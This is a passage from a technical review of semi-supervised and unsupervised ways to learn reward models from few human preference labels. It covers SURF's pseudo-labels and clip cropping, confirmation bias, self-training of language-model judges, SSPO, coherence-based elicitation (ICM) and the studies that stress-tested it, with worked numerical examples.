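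Comparisons between clips don't fit this picture well. The boundary consists of pairs with equal total reward. The difference between two independent draws from one distribution always has its highest density at zero, so when the program draws both clips independently from the same buffer, a reward gap of zero is the most common. SURF avoids this problem by ignoring pairs with small predicted gaps, but it still depends on the reward model being right about most of the pairs with large predicted gaps.

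The benefit of unlabeled examples can be modest even under good conditions. Grandvalet and Bengio generated artificial data in which each of two classes formed its own cluster, and tried 75 combinations of cluster overlap and sample size. A classifier trained on the labeled examples alone had an average error of 14.9%. Adding unlabeled examples lowered it to 14.1%, while labeling all the examples would have lowered it to 10.4%. The gain was largest where the clusters overlapped least.

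### When unlabeled data cannot help

Knowing which inputs occur is useful only if it provides information about the labels. Grandvalet and Bengio, citing an earlier result, point out that if a designer's prior assumes the two are unrelated, unlabeled examples don't change what the model infers about the labels.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) connects this to cause and effect. When someone writes the digit 7, the intention to write a 7 causes the image. The images therefore form clusters that correspond to the digits, and unlabeled images help to find those clusters. When the input causes the label, the paper assumes that the process that produces inputs is independent of the process that turns them into labels. Under that assumption, more inputs provide no information about the second process, so semi-supervised learning doesn't help.

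Preference labels seem to belong to the second case, because the person answers after watching two clips, so the clips cause the answer. The clips come from the robot's body, the simulator and the current policy, none of which depends at first on what this person likes. Later in training, the buffer starts to reflect the person's preferences because the agent has been trained on the learned reward. But that information comes from answers the person has already given, along with any errors the reward model made in learning from them.

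Unlabeled data can still help when the inputs reveal nothing about the labels. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, a survey of the theory, note that a model's average error also depends on which inputs are common. Unlabeled data shows which inputs those are, which can help a model of limited capacity be accurate on them. For a reward model, those inputs are the behavior the agent produces.

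The survey also covers a proof that there is always some possible set of true labels for the unlabeled examples that makes a semi-supervised classifier worse than the ordinary supervised one. The proof applies to a broad class of classifiers trained with a loss that falls steadily as predictions improve. Grandvalet and Bengio's method avoided harm in one unfavorable test, where the true boundary cut through the middle of both clusters, because they chose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out labels and the best value was close to zero. SURF fixes $\lambda$ at 1, so it lacks this protection.

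### How a mistake confirms itself

Suppose a person wants a robot arm to open a drawer. At first the arm moves the drawer only by accident, which happens more often when the arm moves fast. In each of the first ten labeled pairs, the better clip shows both more drawer movement and a faster arm. The reward model gives drawer movement a weight of 1 and arm speed a weight of 2, which agrees with all ten labels.

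The program now draws 1,000 unlabeled pairs, as SURF does after ten labels when the budget is small. In some of them, one clip shows a slow arm opening the drawer (3 for movement and 1 for speed) and the other a fast arm waving in the air. The person would prefer the slow arm every time. With made-up numbers, this is what the reward model predicts:

| Waving clip (movement, speed) | Number of pairs | Gap in favor of waving | Confidence | Gap after more training | Confidence after more training |
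|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 200 | 5 | 99.3% | 10.5 | over 99.99% |
| (0, 4) | 150 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.5 | 99.94% |

With a threshold of 0.99, the first 200 pairs pass and receive wrong labels. Each label marks the clip with less drawer movement and more speed as better, so training lowers the weight on movement and raises the weight on speed. The last two columns are calculated with assumed new weights of 0.5 and 3. With these weights, the other 150 pairs also pass, and the reward model trains on 350 confident wrong labels while still matching all ten human answers.

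One human label on such a pair would correct the reward model strongly, with a gradient close to 1, compared with less than 0.01 for each pseudo-label above the threshold. But SURF, like Christiano and colleagues, asks the person to label the pairs on which three reward models disagree most. If all three make the same mistake about a pair, they agree on it, so the person is unlikely to see it. Meanwhile, the agent learns to wave its arm and fills the buffer with more waving.

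Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the term confirmation bias for this overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. They measured it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. During training, their network became much more certain of its wrong predictions. These were the error rates with a simple form of pseudo-labeling and with two remedies:

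| Method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pseudo-labeling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With blended images | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With blended images and at least 16 labeled images per batch of 100 | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The first remedy trains the network on mixtures of two images, with their labels mixed in the same proportion, which makes its predictions less extreme. The second puts more correctly labeled images in each training batch, which would otherwise contain about one when only 500 images are labeled. SURF already does this, since one pair in five in its batches has a human label.

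The damage was far greater with 500 labels than with 4,000, and methods like SURF are meant for cases where labels are scarce. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also finds that the bias gets worse with fewer labels, and that much of it may develop early in training. Early in SURF's training, the reward model has only a handful of labels, all of them about exploratory behavior.

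Confirmation bias is harder to measure in reward learning, but *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports one sign of it. With ten labels, SURF improved results on robot-arm tasks but worsened them for a one-legged hopper, and the researchers think confirmation bias is the likely reason.

### How well SURF worked

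Park and colleagues tested SURF on six robot-arm tasks and three locomotion tasks, with a scripted teacher and five runs each. SURF did better than PEBBLE on all nine tasks with the same number of labels, and on four of the robot-arm tasks it matched training on the true reward.

The clearest case is Window Open, in which the arm has to slide a window open. With 400 labels, SURF matched training on the true reward and succeeded almost every time, while PEBBLE succeeded about half the time. Park and colleagues conclude that PEBBLE needs about six times as many labels, because Lee and colleagues had reported that it solved the task with 2,500. That was the smallest budget in Lee and colleagues' robot-arm tests, so PEBBLE may need fewer, which would make the saving less than sixfold.

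Cropping also contributes to the gain. In an ablation on the walking task with 100 labels, Park and colleagues added pseudo-labels and cropping to PEBBLE, separately and together. Pseudo-labels alone made learning faster and raised the final score considerably. Cropping helped with or without pseudo-labels, and the combination worked best. The pattern was similar on Window Open and on a hammering task with 10,000 labels.

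SURF was also tested on the walking task with budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels. It helped at every budget, and most at 50 and 100. If confirmation bias had dominated, pseudo-labels should have been least useful with so few labels. Perhaps walking is an easy case because staying upright and moving forward go together, so even a rough reward model ranks most pairs correctly.

Park and colleagues tested the settings on the same task, with 100 labels:

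- **Threshold:** 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar results, and 0.95 was worse. Image classifiers often use 0.95, but with only two possible answers a model reaches that level more easily.
- **Unlabeled pairs per labeled pair:** 1, 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Performance fell slightly with 7, possibly because the reward model overfitted to the unlabeled pairs.
- **Weight of the pseudo-labels:** Values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2 made more difference than the other two settings, and Park and colleagues expect that tuning it would improve their results further.

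In practice, tuning $\lambda$ would be difficult. Researchers could compare settings in simulation because the task has a true reward to measure the result against. But someone teaching a robot a new behavior would have to collect more labels to judge each setting.

SURF also worked from camera images. With 200 labels, a walker that saw only pixels did about as well as one trained on the true reward. All the labels in these experiments came from a scripted teacher that never made a mistake, rather than from people. This probably makes pseudo-labels look better than they would with human labels, because a reward model that learns from a wrong human answer can copy the error into many other pairs. In *STRAPPER*, Kang, He and colleagues (2023) made the scripted teacher's answers noisier on the walking task and found that training with ordinary pseudo-labels could become unstable.

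### Other ways to choose or make the labels

Kang and colleagues' own method trains a series of reward models. A teacher model learns from the human labels and then labels the unlabeled pairs. A student model trains on both sets and becomes the next teacher. Unlike SURF, the method can use the teacher's predicted probabilities as labels, so a pair can receive a label of 50%.

This lets a different kind of error spread. For example, two clips might both show a car driving smoothly, but in one the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. A teacher that hasn't finished learning predicts a tie because the clips are similar, and the student learns that the difference doesn't matter. To counter this, Kang and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the student toward confident predictions. With three runs per task, their method matched or beat SURF on robot-arm tasks, but the penalty lowered scores on locomotion.

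This is nearly the opposite of Arazo and colleagues' remedy, which makes predictions less confident. Raising confidence helps when a reward model is uncertain about pairs it could get right. It does harm when the model has already learned the wrong feature, and lowering confidence suits that case better. With only a few labels, the designer has little evidence about which problem the model has.

*SemiReward* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2023) replaces the confidence test with a second network that grades pseudo-labels. This network is trained on labeled examples, where each proposed label can be compared with the true one. On image, text and audio tasks, the labels it selected were 3.1 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than those chosen by a strong confidence-based method. Li and colleagues didn't test it on preferences, and a grader trained on the same few labels could easily share the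 reward model's errors, since all ten labels in the drawer example would train it to treat speed as good.

For personalized language models, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the confidence scores on human labels alone and restarts the reward model from random weights in each round. Restarting should keep old mistakes from building up in the weights.

The same difficulty occurs when robots learn by imitation, where a model fills in missing actions instead of missing preferences. *Semi-Supervised Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) warns that these actions can be wrong even when the model is confident in them. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) keeps a new label only if later versions of the policy agree with it. Because those versions can all agree on a wrong label, the method also trains toward a set of acceptable actions instead of one exact action.

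Luu and colleagues' method, VOTP, labels clips without using the reward model, so the model's early mistakes can't reinforce themselves. VOTP uses a network pretrained on videos of everyday human activities to turn each clip into a list of numbers. It then matches unlabeled clips to labeled ones so that the total distance between matched clips is as small as possible, a calculation known as optimal transport. If one unlabeled clip mostly matches clips the teacher preferred and another mostly matches clips the teacher rejected, VOTP labels the first as better. It adds up this evidence over all the labeled pairs and keeps the label if the total is large enough.

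Luu and colleagues used ten labels per task and 10,000 or 50,000 unlabeled pairs from recorded data, with five runs each. On four locomotion datasets, the average score was 93 with VOTP's labels, 65 with the ten labels alone, and 92 when a scripted teacher correctly labeled the remaining pairs. On four robot-arm tasks, the success rate was 68% with VOTP, 31% with the ten labels alone, and 80% with correct labels throughout. A rival method that ranks the judged clips in a list reached 64% on the arm tasks without pseudo-labels, so better use of the human answers can achieve much of the gain there.

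VOTP also has a threshold, and raising it generally helped until too few pairs were left. SURF can always draw more pairs from its buffer, but VOTP needs a video of every clip, which takes time to produce. On a physical arm, VOTP lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts with five human labels, compared with 5 of 10 without pseudo-labels. With ten human labels, it opened a drawer in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10 without pseudo-labels.

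VOTP uses the video network to measure how similar clips are, and it relies on the assumption that people would judge similar clips alike. Luu and colleagues acknowledge that any biases in the network may carry over to the learned reward and the robot's behavior.

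## Machine-made preference labels for language models

SURF's reward model starts from random weights, so all the information in its pseudo-labels comes from a few teacher answers and the clips in the buffer. A language model that labels text has already been trained on writing about honesty, rudeness and correct arithmetic, so its pseudo-labels can add information about what people generally want. However, those labels can be wrong, even at high confidence, for a person who wants something else.

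Unlabeled text is easy to get. A language model can write any number of answers to one prompt, and developers already have large collections of questions with a single answer each, used for fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model on examples). "Few labels" usually means more labels here than in robot studies, which often use 100, as the self-training studies below use between about 600 and 175,000.

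### Self-training round by round

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, trained language models to judge pairs of answers. Their models don't score each answer separately. Two of the three read the prompt and both answers and predict the letter A or B, and the probability of that letter serves as the confidence. The method, SSRM, works in rounds:

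1. The model trains on the small labeled set.
2. It labels every remaining pair with the letter it finds more probable.
3. The program keeps the pairs where that probability is at least 0.8.
4. Training starts again from the original model, with one pass over the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels together. The new model then repeats step 2.

Without the filter in step 3, a model would only learn to repeat its own predictions. The threshold is much looser than SURF's 0.99.

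He and colleagues combined eight public preference datasets with about 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. They gave Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, one-sixteenth of the labels (43,750) and the smaller Gemma-2B a quarter (175,000). PairRM, with 0.4 billion weights, was already a trained reward model, so they gave it no more labels and used a separate set of unlabeled pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, so guessing scores 50%.

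| Stage | Gemma-2B | Llama3-8B | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 48.3% | 52.0% | 58.0% |
| After the small labeled set | 52.4% | 68.8% | – |
| After round 1 | 55.3% | 79.0% | 68.7% |
| After round 2 | 62.2% | 82.8% | 69.0% |
| After round 3 | 62.5% | 84.2% | 70.1% |
| With all the labels | 65.8% | 86.2% | – |

Gemma-2B stopped improving after round 2, and PairRM made nearly all its progress in round 1. Llama3-8B still gained 1.4 points in round 3, when machine labels made up 88% of its training pairs. Self-training closed 76% of the gap to full supervision for Gemma-2B and 88% for Llama3-8B.

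Self-training reduced the number of labels Llama3-8B needed by a factor of about four, a saving of about 131,000 labels. With one-sixteenth of the labels, it achieved almost exactly the 83.7% that the same model scored with a quarter of them and no self-training. Comparing the result with full supervision gives a sixteenfold saving, but this is misleading because the last labels added so little. He and colleagues chose one-sixteenth for Llama3-8B because a quarter would have left little room for improvement.

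Self-training also preserved a mistake in one model and largely repaired it in the other, which the averages don't show. RewardBench has a category of ordinary chat, where the better answer tends to be longer, and one of hard chat, where it tends to be simpler. After training on its first labels, Gemma-2B fell from 50% to 36% on hard chat, and after three rounds of self-training it was still at 36%. A score that far below chance means the model had learned a rule that is wrong for these pairs, probably that longer answers are better. Training on all the labels brought it only to 37.5%, so the rule came from the data. Llama3-8B fell to 41% after its first labels, but self-training brought it back to 59%. He and colleagues think the larger model had the capacity to learn both categories at once.

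He and colleagues also tested whether better labels lead to a better policy. They had Gemma-2B label the whole collection before and after self-training, and used each set of labels to train a new policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, the policy trained on the earlier labels scored 1.76 and the one trained on the later labels scored 2.29. Both scores are very low, but the increase is consistent with better labels producing a better policy.

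### Learning from answers that have no rival

SSRM needs two answers to every prompt. Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), which Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, also learns from single answers, such as those in fine-tuning data.

SSPO has no separate reward model. It calculates the reward of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ from the policy $\pi$ that it is training:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

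Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 10. An answer gets a high reward if the model assigns its tokens high probability on average. Lee and colleagues take this definition from an earlier method, SimPO. Training on labeled pairs makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. SSPO then counts each single answer as winning if its reward is above a threshold $\delta$, and as losing otherwise.

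A theorem states when such a threshold exists. Suppose there are $n$ labeled pairs, and that the rewards of losing and winning answers are independent draws from two distributions with means $\mu_l<\mu_w$. Both distributions must be sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer. Their spreads are $\sigma_l$ and $\sigma_w$. If there are distances $t_1,t_2\ge 0$ with

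$$n\left(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2}+e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\right)\le\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_l+t_1=\mu_w-t_2=\delta^*,$$

then, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every losing answer in the labeled set has a reward below $\delta^*$ and every winning answer has one above it.

These conditions are demanding. With 611 pairs, normal distributions of equal spread and $\alpha=0.05$, the two means must be about nine standard deviations apart. A reward that separates answers this well has already been learned, and the theorem doesn't give the number of labels needed to learn it. The theorem also applies only to the labeled answers. Lee and colleagues describe it as a conceptual foundation.

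Another weakness of a single threshold is that it compares answers to different prompts, while preference labels compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a right and a wrong answer about the capital of France have rewards of −1 and −3, and a good and a bad poem have rewards of −12 and −15. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the poems have lower rewards because their wording is harder to predict. A threshold of −8 therefore marks the wrong capital as winning and the good poem as losing, and no other threshold would sort all four correctly.

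In practice, SSPO estimates the threshold from the labeled pairs in each training batch. It fits a smooth curve to the rewards of the winning answers, $\hat p_w$, and another to those of the losing ones, $\hat p_l$, and finds the point that misclassifies the fewest:

$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_\delta\left[P(\text{win})\int_{-\infty}^{\delta}\hat p_w(r)\,dr+P(\text{lose})\int_{\delta}^{\infty}\hat p_l(r)\,dr\right].$$

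The threshold moves only 5% of the way toward each new estimate, so it follows the changing rewards gradually. $P(\text{win})$ is the assumed share of good answers among the unpaired ones, and Lee and colleagues set it to 0.5.

The two kinds of data share one loss:

$$\gamma\,R_{\text{pairs}}+(1-\gamma)\,R_{\text{single}},\qquad \gamma=\max\left(\gamma_{\min},\,e^{-\lambda\tau}\right).$$

$R_{\text{pairs}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the labeled pairs, with a margin by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's. $R_{\text{single}}$ compares each single answer with a hypothetical answer whose reward is exactly $\hat\delta$. Training begins with $\gamma=1$, when only the labeled pairs count. As the step number $\tau$ grows, $\gamma$ falls, but never below the labeled share of the data, which is 2.9% with 611 pairs and 20,786 single answers. SSPO has no confidence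 threshold, so even an answer whose reward is very close to $\hat\delta$ gets a pseudo-label. To guard against confirmation bias, SSPO gives the pseudo-labels influence only after the labeled pairs have shaped the reward.

### What the unpaired answers contribute

Lee and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and on 10% of UltraChat, a collection of conversations for fine-tuning. They evaluated the results with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rates below are corrected for GPT-4-Turbo's bias toward long answers. In SPA, the strongest rival on this measure, the model writes new pairs and labels them itself. The two versions "with imitation" train on the labeled pairs as usual and simply learn to reproduce every UltraChat answer.

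| Method | Win rate with 611 labels | Win rate with 6,113 labels |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| SimPO with imitation | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| DPO with imitation | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

The paper's main result is that SSPO with 1% of the labels beat every competing method that had 10% and didn't imitate UltraChat. This result depends on the model and the measure. Without the length correction, SPA with 10% of the labels was slightly ahead of SSPO with 1%, at 18.7% to 18.1%. On Llama3-8B, SSPO with 1% reached 14.8%, while KTO with 10% reached 16.7%.

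Adding imitation of UltraChat answers to DPO, without pseudo-labels, raised the win rate by 9.5 points with 611 labels. SSPO's sorting of the same answers into winners and losers added another 0.2 points. Compared with SimPO, from which SSPO takes its reward, sorting added 1.6 points with 611 labels and 2.7 with 6,113. Most of the apparent saving in labels therefore came from more training on UltraChat, which the starting models had already trained on once.

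Lee and colleagues value fine-tuning data because it can contain expert knowledge. If experts wrote the answers, the data also contains their judgment. An expert who writes a treatment plan has in effect preferred it to all the worse plans a model might produce, and has spent more effort than a comparison would take. An experiment with 611 comparisons and 20,786 expert answers would therefore use far more human judgment than "1% of a preference dataset" suggests. UltraChat and UltraFeedback, however, are commonly described as the work of language models. If that is right, SSPO's result shows that a small model can learn from the writing and ratings of larger ones, but provides little evidence about human labels.

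One of the paper's examples suggests that the model picks up the style of these answers. When asked how to sew a button on a shirt, KTO's model gave a vague two-sentence reply. SSPO's model gave numbered steps in the style of an UltraChat answer about the same task, though plain imitation could also teach that style.

A small test with artificial data also shows how much of a model's accuracy can come from something other than the labels. Lee and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to prefer the shortest word in a list to the longest. In one version, they swapped winner and loser in half of the labels, which left no information about which kind of word was better. Given ten such labels and 1,000 unpaired examples, SSPO chose correctly 76% of the time. With 100 labels, it fell to 56%. Lee and colleagues present this as robustness to noise, but the correct choices can't have come from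 labels like these. GPT-2 probably favored short words before training, because common words tend to be short, and the pseudo-labels strengthened that tendency until there were enough useless labels to outweigh it.

There is a way to use machine labels that doesn't depend on their being right. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, train a separate model to predict preferences, and then minimize

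$$L_{\text{human}}-L_{\text{machine}}^{\text{same pairs}}+L_{\text{machine}}^{\text{new pairs}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the human labels. The second is the loss on the same pairs with the machine's predictions as labels, and the third uses its predictions on many new pairs from the same language model. Suppose the three losses are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.55. The machine's loss is higher on the new pairs, which suggests that the labeled pairs were easier than usual by chance, so the estimate rises by the difference, from 0.60 to 0.65. If the machine is biased, the same bias enters the second and third terms and cancels on average. The method needs access to the language model that wrote the labeled answers, which developers usually have. On a public dataset from Anthropic, 53% to 98% of its answers beat those of nine other methods. The correction reduces the effect of chance in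 a small sample, but it is designed to keep the machine's predictions from changing the result on average, so it can't fill in preferences the way SSRM and SSPO try to.

### Labels from consistency alone

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use no human labels at all. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels that fit together best in the view of a pretrained model. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it maximizes

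$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\left(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\right)-I(D).$$

Each term in the sum is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to one example's label, given all the other examples and their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as A being better than B and B better than A, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$. Without $I(D)$, the search can give every example the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless. This almost always happened on pairs of assistant answers.

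Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the reverse of each. There are four ways to label these claims true or false without contradiction. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless makes each label easy to predict from the other. Labeling lying and hacking as more harmless is just as consistent, and it scores lower only because the model has already learned what "harmless" means.

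The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it sometimes keeps the change, but less often as the search goes on. It can also correct earlier labels.

On Alpaca, a set of paired assistant answers, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters agreed with the majority of four human judges 68.0% of the time after training on ICM's labels, and 65.5% of the time after training on human labels, one person per pair.

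For the main test, Wen and colleagues had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs by which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on Anthropic's human labels. A reward model built on the larger Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants. Their average scores were equal, but the assistant trained with machine labels did better at chat and safety and worse at math and code.

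The comparison between the reward models is less favorable to ICM. Its reward model reached 79% on RewardBench, 6% better than one trained on 512 human labels but worse than one trained on 5,000. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM slightly outperformed even 5,000 human labels. Anthropic also reported that the unsupervised reward model beat the human-supervised one when it first announced the method, with an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wen and colleagues expect ICM to win again once models are far better than people at the tasks, though in these experiments the more capable model gained more from the human labels.

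ICM fails when the pretrained model has no information about what the person wants. Wen and colleagues invented a person who loves poems about the sun and, in each pair of poems, labeled the one containing the word "sun" as better. They instructed the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain this result. It treats coherence as a form of regularization, like the penalty on large weights in the coffee mug example, with the pretrained model as the prior. Among the behaviors that fit the available labels, the method picks the one most likely under the pretrained model. When there are no labels, the prior alone determines the choice.

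### Stress tests in 2026

The first doubt about ICM is how much its search contributes. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same datasets. Just putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example came within a point of the result with correct labels. The pretrained model could evidently judge these answers already and only needed to see what the task looked like. A simple form of self-training, which uses the model's predictions as examples for the next round and removes contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

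These results held for training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about another 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. Large sets of correct labels seem to give the model information it didn't already have.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then collapsed to 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. Someone without correct labels couldn't have known when to stop the search. ICM's near-perfect match with full supervision on a dataset of true and false answers to trick questions is partly an artifact, because the rule for contradictions had used the correct labels to decide which answers belonged together.

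A more basic problem is that the most coherent set of labels may reflect the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several unsupervised methods, though not ICM itself, which was too expensive to run. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two math solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

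Canavan and colleagues then mixed math problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the math and unsure about the opinions, but the methods they tested were about equally confident about both. Their summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, adds that the self-training method ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. A reward model trained on such labels would have a political position that nobody had chosen, and checking its accuracy on math wouldn't reveal it.

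Telling the model whose values to represent helps, as long as its training data covered those people well enough. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict how people in 13 countries answer survey questions. With ICM's labels as examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the most common answer 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for real survey answers. When they scrambled ICM's labels without changing how many were correct, the model's accuracy fell by about eight points. They conclude that the labels' coherence matters more than their accuracy. The result could also mean that the model learns most easily from labels that match its existing predictions, and that these predictions were mostly right for the countries in the survey.

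ICM's labels were least reliable for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. Mahbub and colleagues filled in the real answer to the question ICM was least confident about in each of four parts of the data, then ran the search again. These four labels raised accuracy for Nigeria by 33 points, to 70%, compared with only 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. Accuracy also improved for Indonesia and Britain, but didn't change significantly for the remaining ten countries. The experiment used a single random seed, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

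## Altered copies of labeled comparisons

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone mirrors it, so one labeled photograph can serve as two training examples. Researchers call this data augmentation. For preferences, the designer chooses a change $T$, applies it to both clips in a labeled pair, and trains the reward model on the altered pair with the person's original answer. The person never saw the altered pair, so the designer is assuming that

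$$y(T\sigma^1,T\sigma^2)=y(\sigma^1,\sigma^2),$$

where $y$ is the answer the person would give. When this holds, each copy is a correct label that costs nothing. When it fails, the copy is a wrong label, and the reward model trains on it as if it came from the person. SURF's confidence threshold doesn't catch such errors, because it applies only to pseudo-labels.

### Cropping clips

SURF's own form of augmentation is temporal cropping. Park and colleagues reasoned that people would probably keep their preference if both clips were slightly shorter or started at a slightly different moment. The clips last 60 steps, and the program makes a new copy each time it trains on a pair:

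1. It draws a length between 45 and 55 steps.
2. It draws a starting point for each clip separately.
3. It cuts that many consecutive steps out of each clip and keeps the label.

Both crops have the same length because the reward model sums rewards over steps, so a longer crop could score higher just by being longer. For most tasks with camera images, the clips last 54 steps and the crops last 48 to 52.

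One labeled pair of 60-step clips has 1,441 possible crops, but they provide far less information than 1,441 labels because they overlap so much. The reward model scores each step separately, so the crops differ only in which end steps are missing, and all of them include the middle 30 steps. In effect, the designer assumes that nothing in the first or last 15 steps decides the answer.

SURF crops unlabeled pairs too. The reward model predicts the preference from the full clips and then trains on the crops with that prediction as the label. This is a form of consistency regularization, which trains a model to give the same prediction for an example and its altered copy.

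Park and colleagues compared cropping with two changes that other researchers had used when training policies. Random scaling multiplies all the numbers in a clip's states by one factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Gaussian noise adds a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, to each number. On the walking task with 100 labels and five runs, scaling improved PEBBLE less than cropping did, and noise made PEBBLE worse. Combining either one with cropping did not improve results further. Cropping helped at every strength they tried, though slightly less when the clip length could vary by 40 steps than by 20.

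These results make sense given what the copies look like. A crop still shows something the robot did. Scaling by 0.8 lowers a torso from 1.3 meters to 1.04, a height that might fit a crouching robot, but the better of two clips will often still look better. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 can easily move the torso by a meter, putting it near the floor or high in the air, and the person's answer is weak evidence of how they would judge a robot in that position.

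### A collision in the last step

Cropping can make a label wrong by removing the moment that decided the person's preference. Suppose two clips of a car last ten steps each. In clip A, the car drives smoothly for nine steps, earning a reward of 1 per step, then hits a pedestrian, for a reward of −20. In clip B, it weaves a little but hits nobody, earning 0.5 per step. The person prefers B.

| Part of the clips | Total for A | Total for B | Better clip | Label |
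|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps | −11 | 5 | B | B |
| First eight steps | 8 | 4 | A | B |

A reward model that had learned the true rewards would give B a probability of 1.8% on the cropped pair. The loss would be 4.0 and the gradient would have size 0.98, so training on this pair strongly shifts the model away from the correct rewards. It trains the model to reward weaving more than smooth driving. If other labels favor smooth driving equally often, the loss is lowest when both kinds of driving get the same reward, and the model then can't predict which one the person prefers, even though the person cares about the difference.

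Two-thirds of all eight-step crops of clip A leave out the collision. With SURF's lengths, about 90% of crops would leave out a collision in the last of 60 steps, but every crop would include a collision in the middle 30 steps. A collision that ends the episode is in the last step of every clip that shows it. This problem was probably rare in SURF's benchmark tasks, since a walker or a robot arm usually earns its reward gradually.

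Two pairs of clips can be almost the same and still need opposite labels, because people may reject a whole clip over one fatal action. Kang and colleagues named this problem the similarity trap when they developed STRAPPER, their self-training method.

### The assumption behind consistency

The similarity trap undermines a theoretical argument for consistency regularization. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that a network trained on pseudo-labels can become more accurate than the model that supplied them, provided it also gives the same answer for neighboring examples. The proof relies on two assumptions. Under expansion, any small group of examples in a class has many neighbors in the same class outside the group, so wrongly labeled examples tend to have correctly labeled neighbors. Under separation,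 neighbors rarely belong to different classes. Write $\mathcal{B}(x)$ for all the points very close to some altered copy of $x$, and $G^*(x)$ for the true label. Separation then requires

$$P\left(\text{some } x'\in\mathcal{B}(x)\text{ has }G^*(x')\ne G^*(x)\right)\le\mu$$

for a small $\mu$. With photographs this is plausible, since small changes rarely turn a cat into a dog.

For preferences, $x$ is a pair of clips and $G^*(x)$ is the person's answer. The pair with the collision and its crop are neighbors with opposite answers. The many pairs with nearly equal totals also violate separation, because a tiny change can reverse which clip has the higher total, but those reversals do little harm because the person hardly cares which clip wins. Cropping out a collision matters much more, yet both kinds of violation count equally toward $\mu$.

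### Four semi-supervised methods compared

Kang and colleagues added four semi-supervised methods to PEBBLE. Three of them use consistency:

| Method | Source of the training signal | Use of altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labeling, as in SURF | Confident predictions | None |
| Plain consistency regularization | Agreement between predictions, with no pseudo-labels | Two altered copies must get the same prediction |
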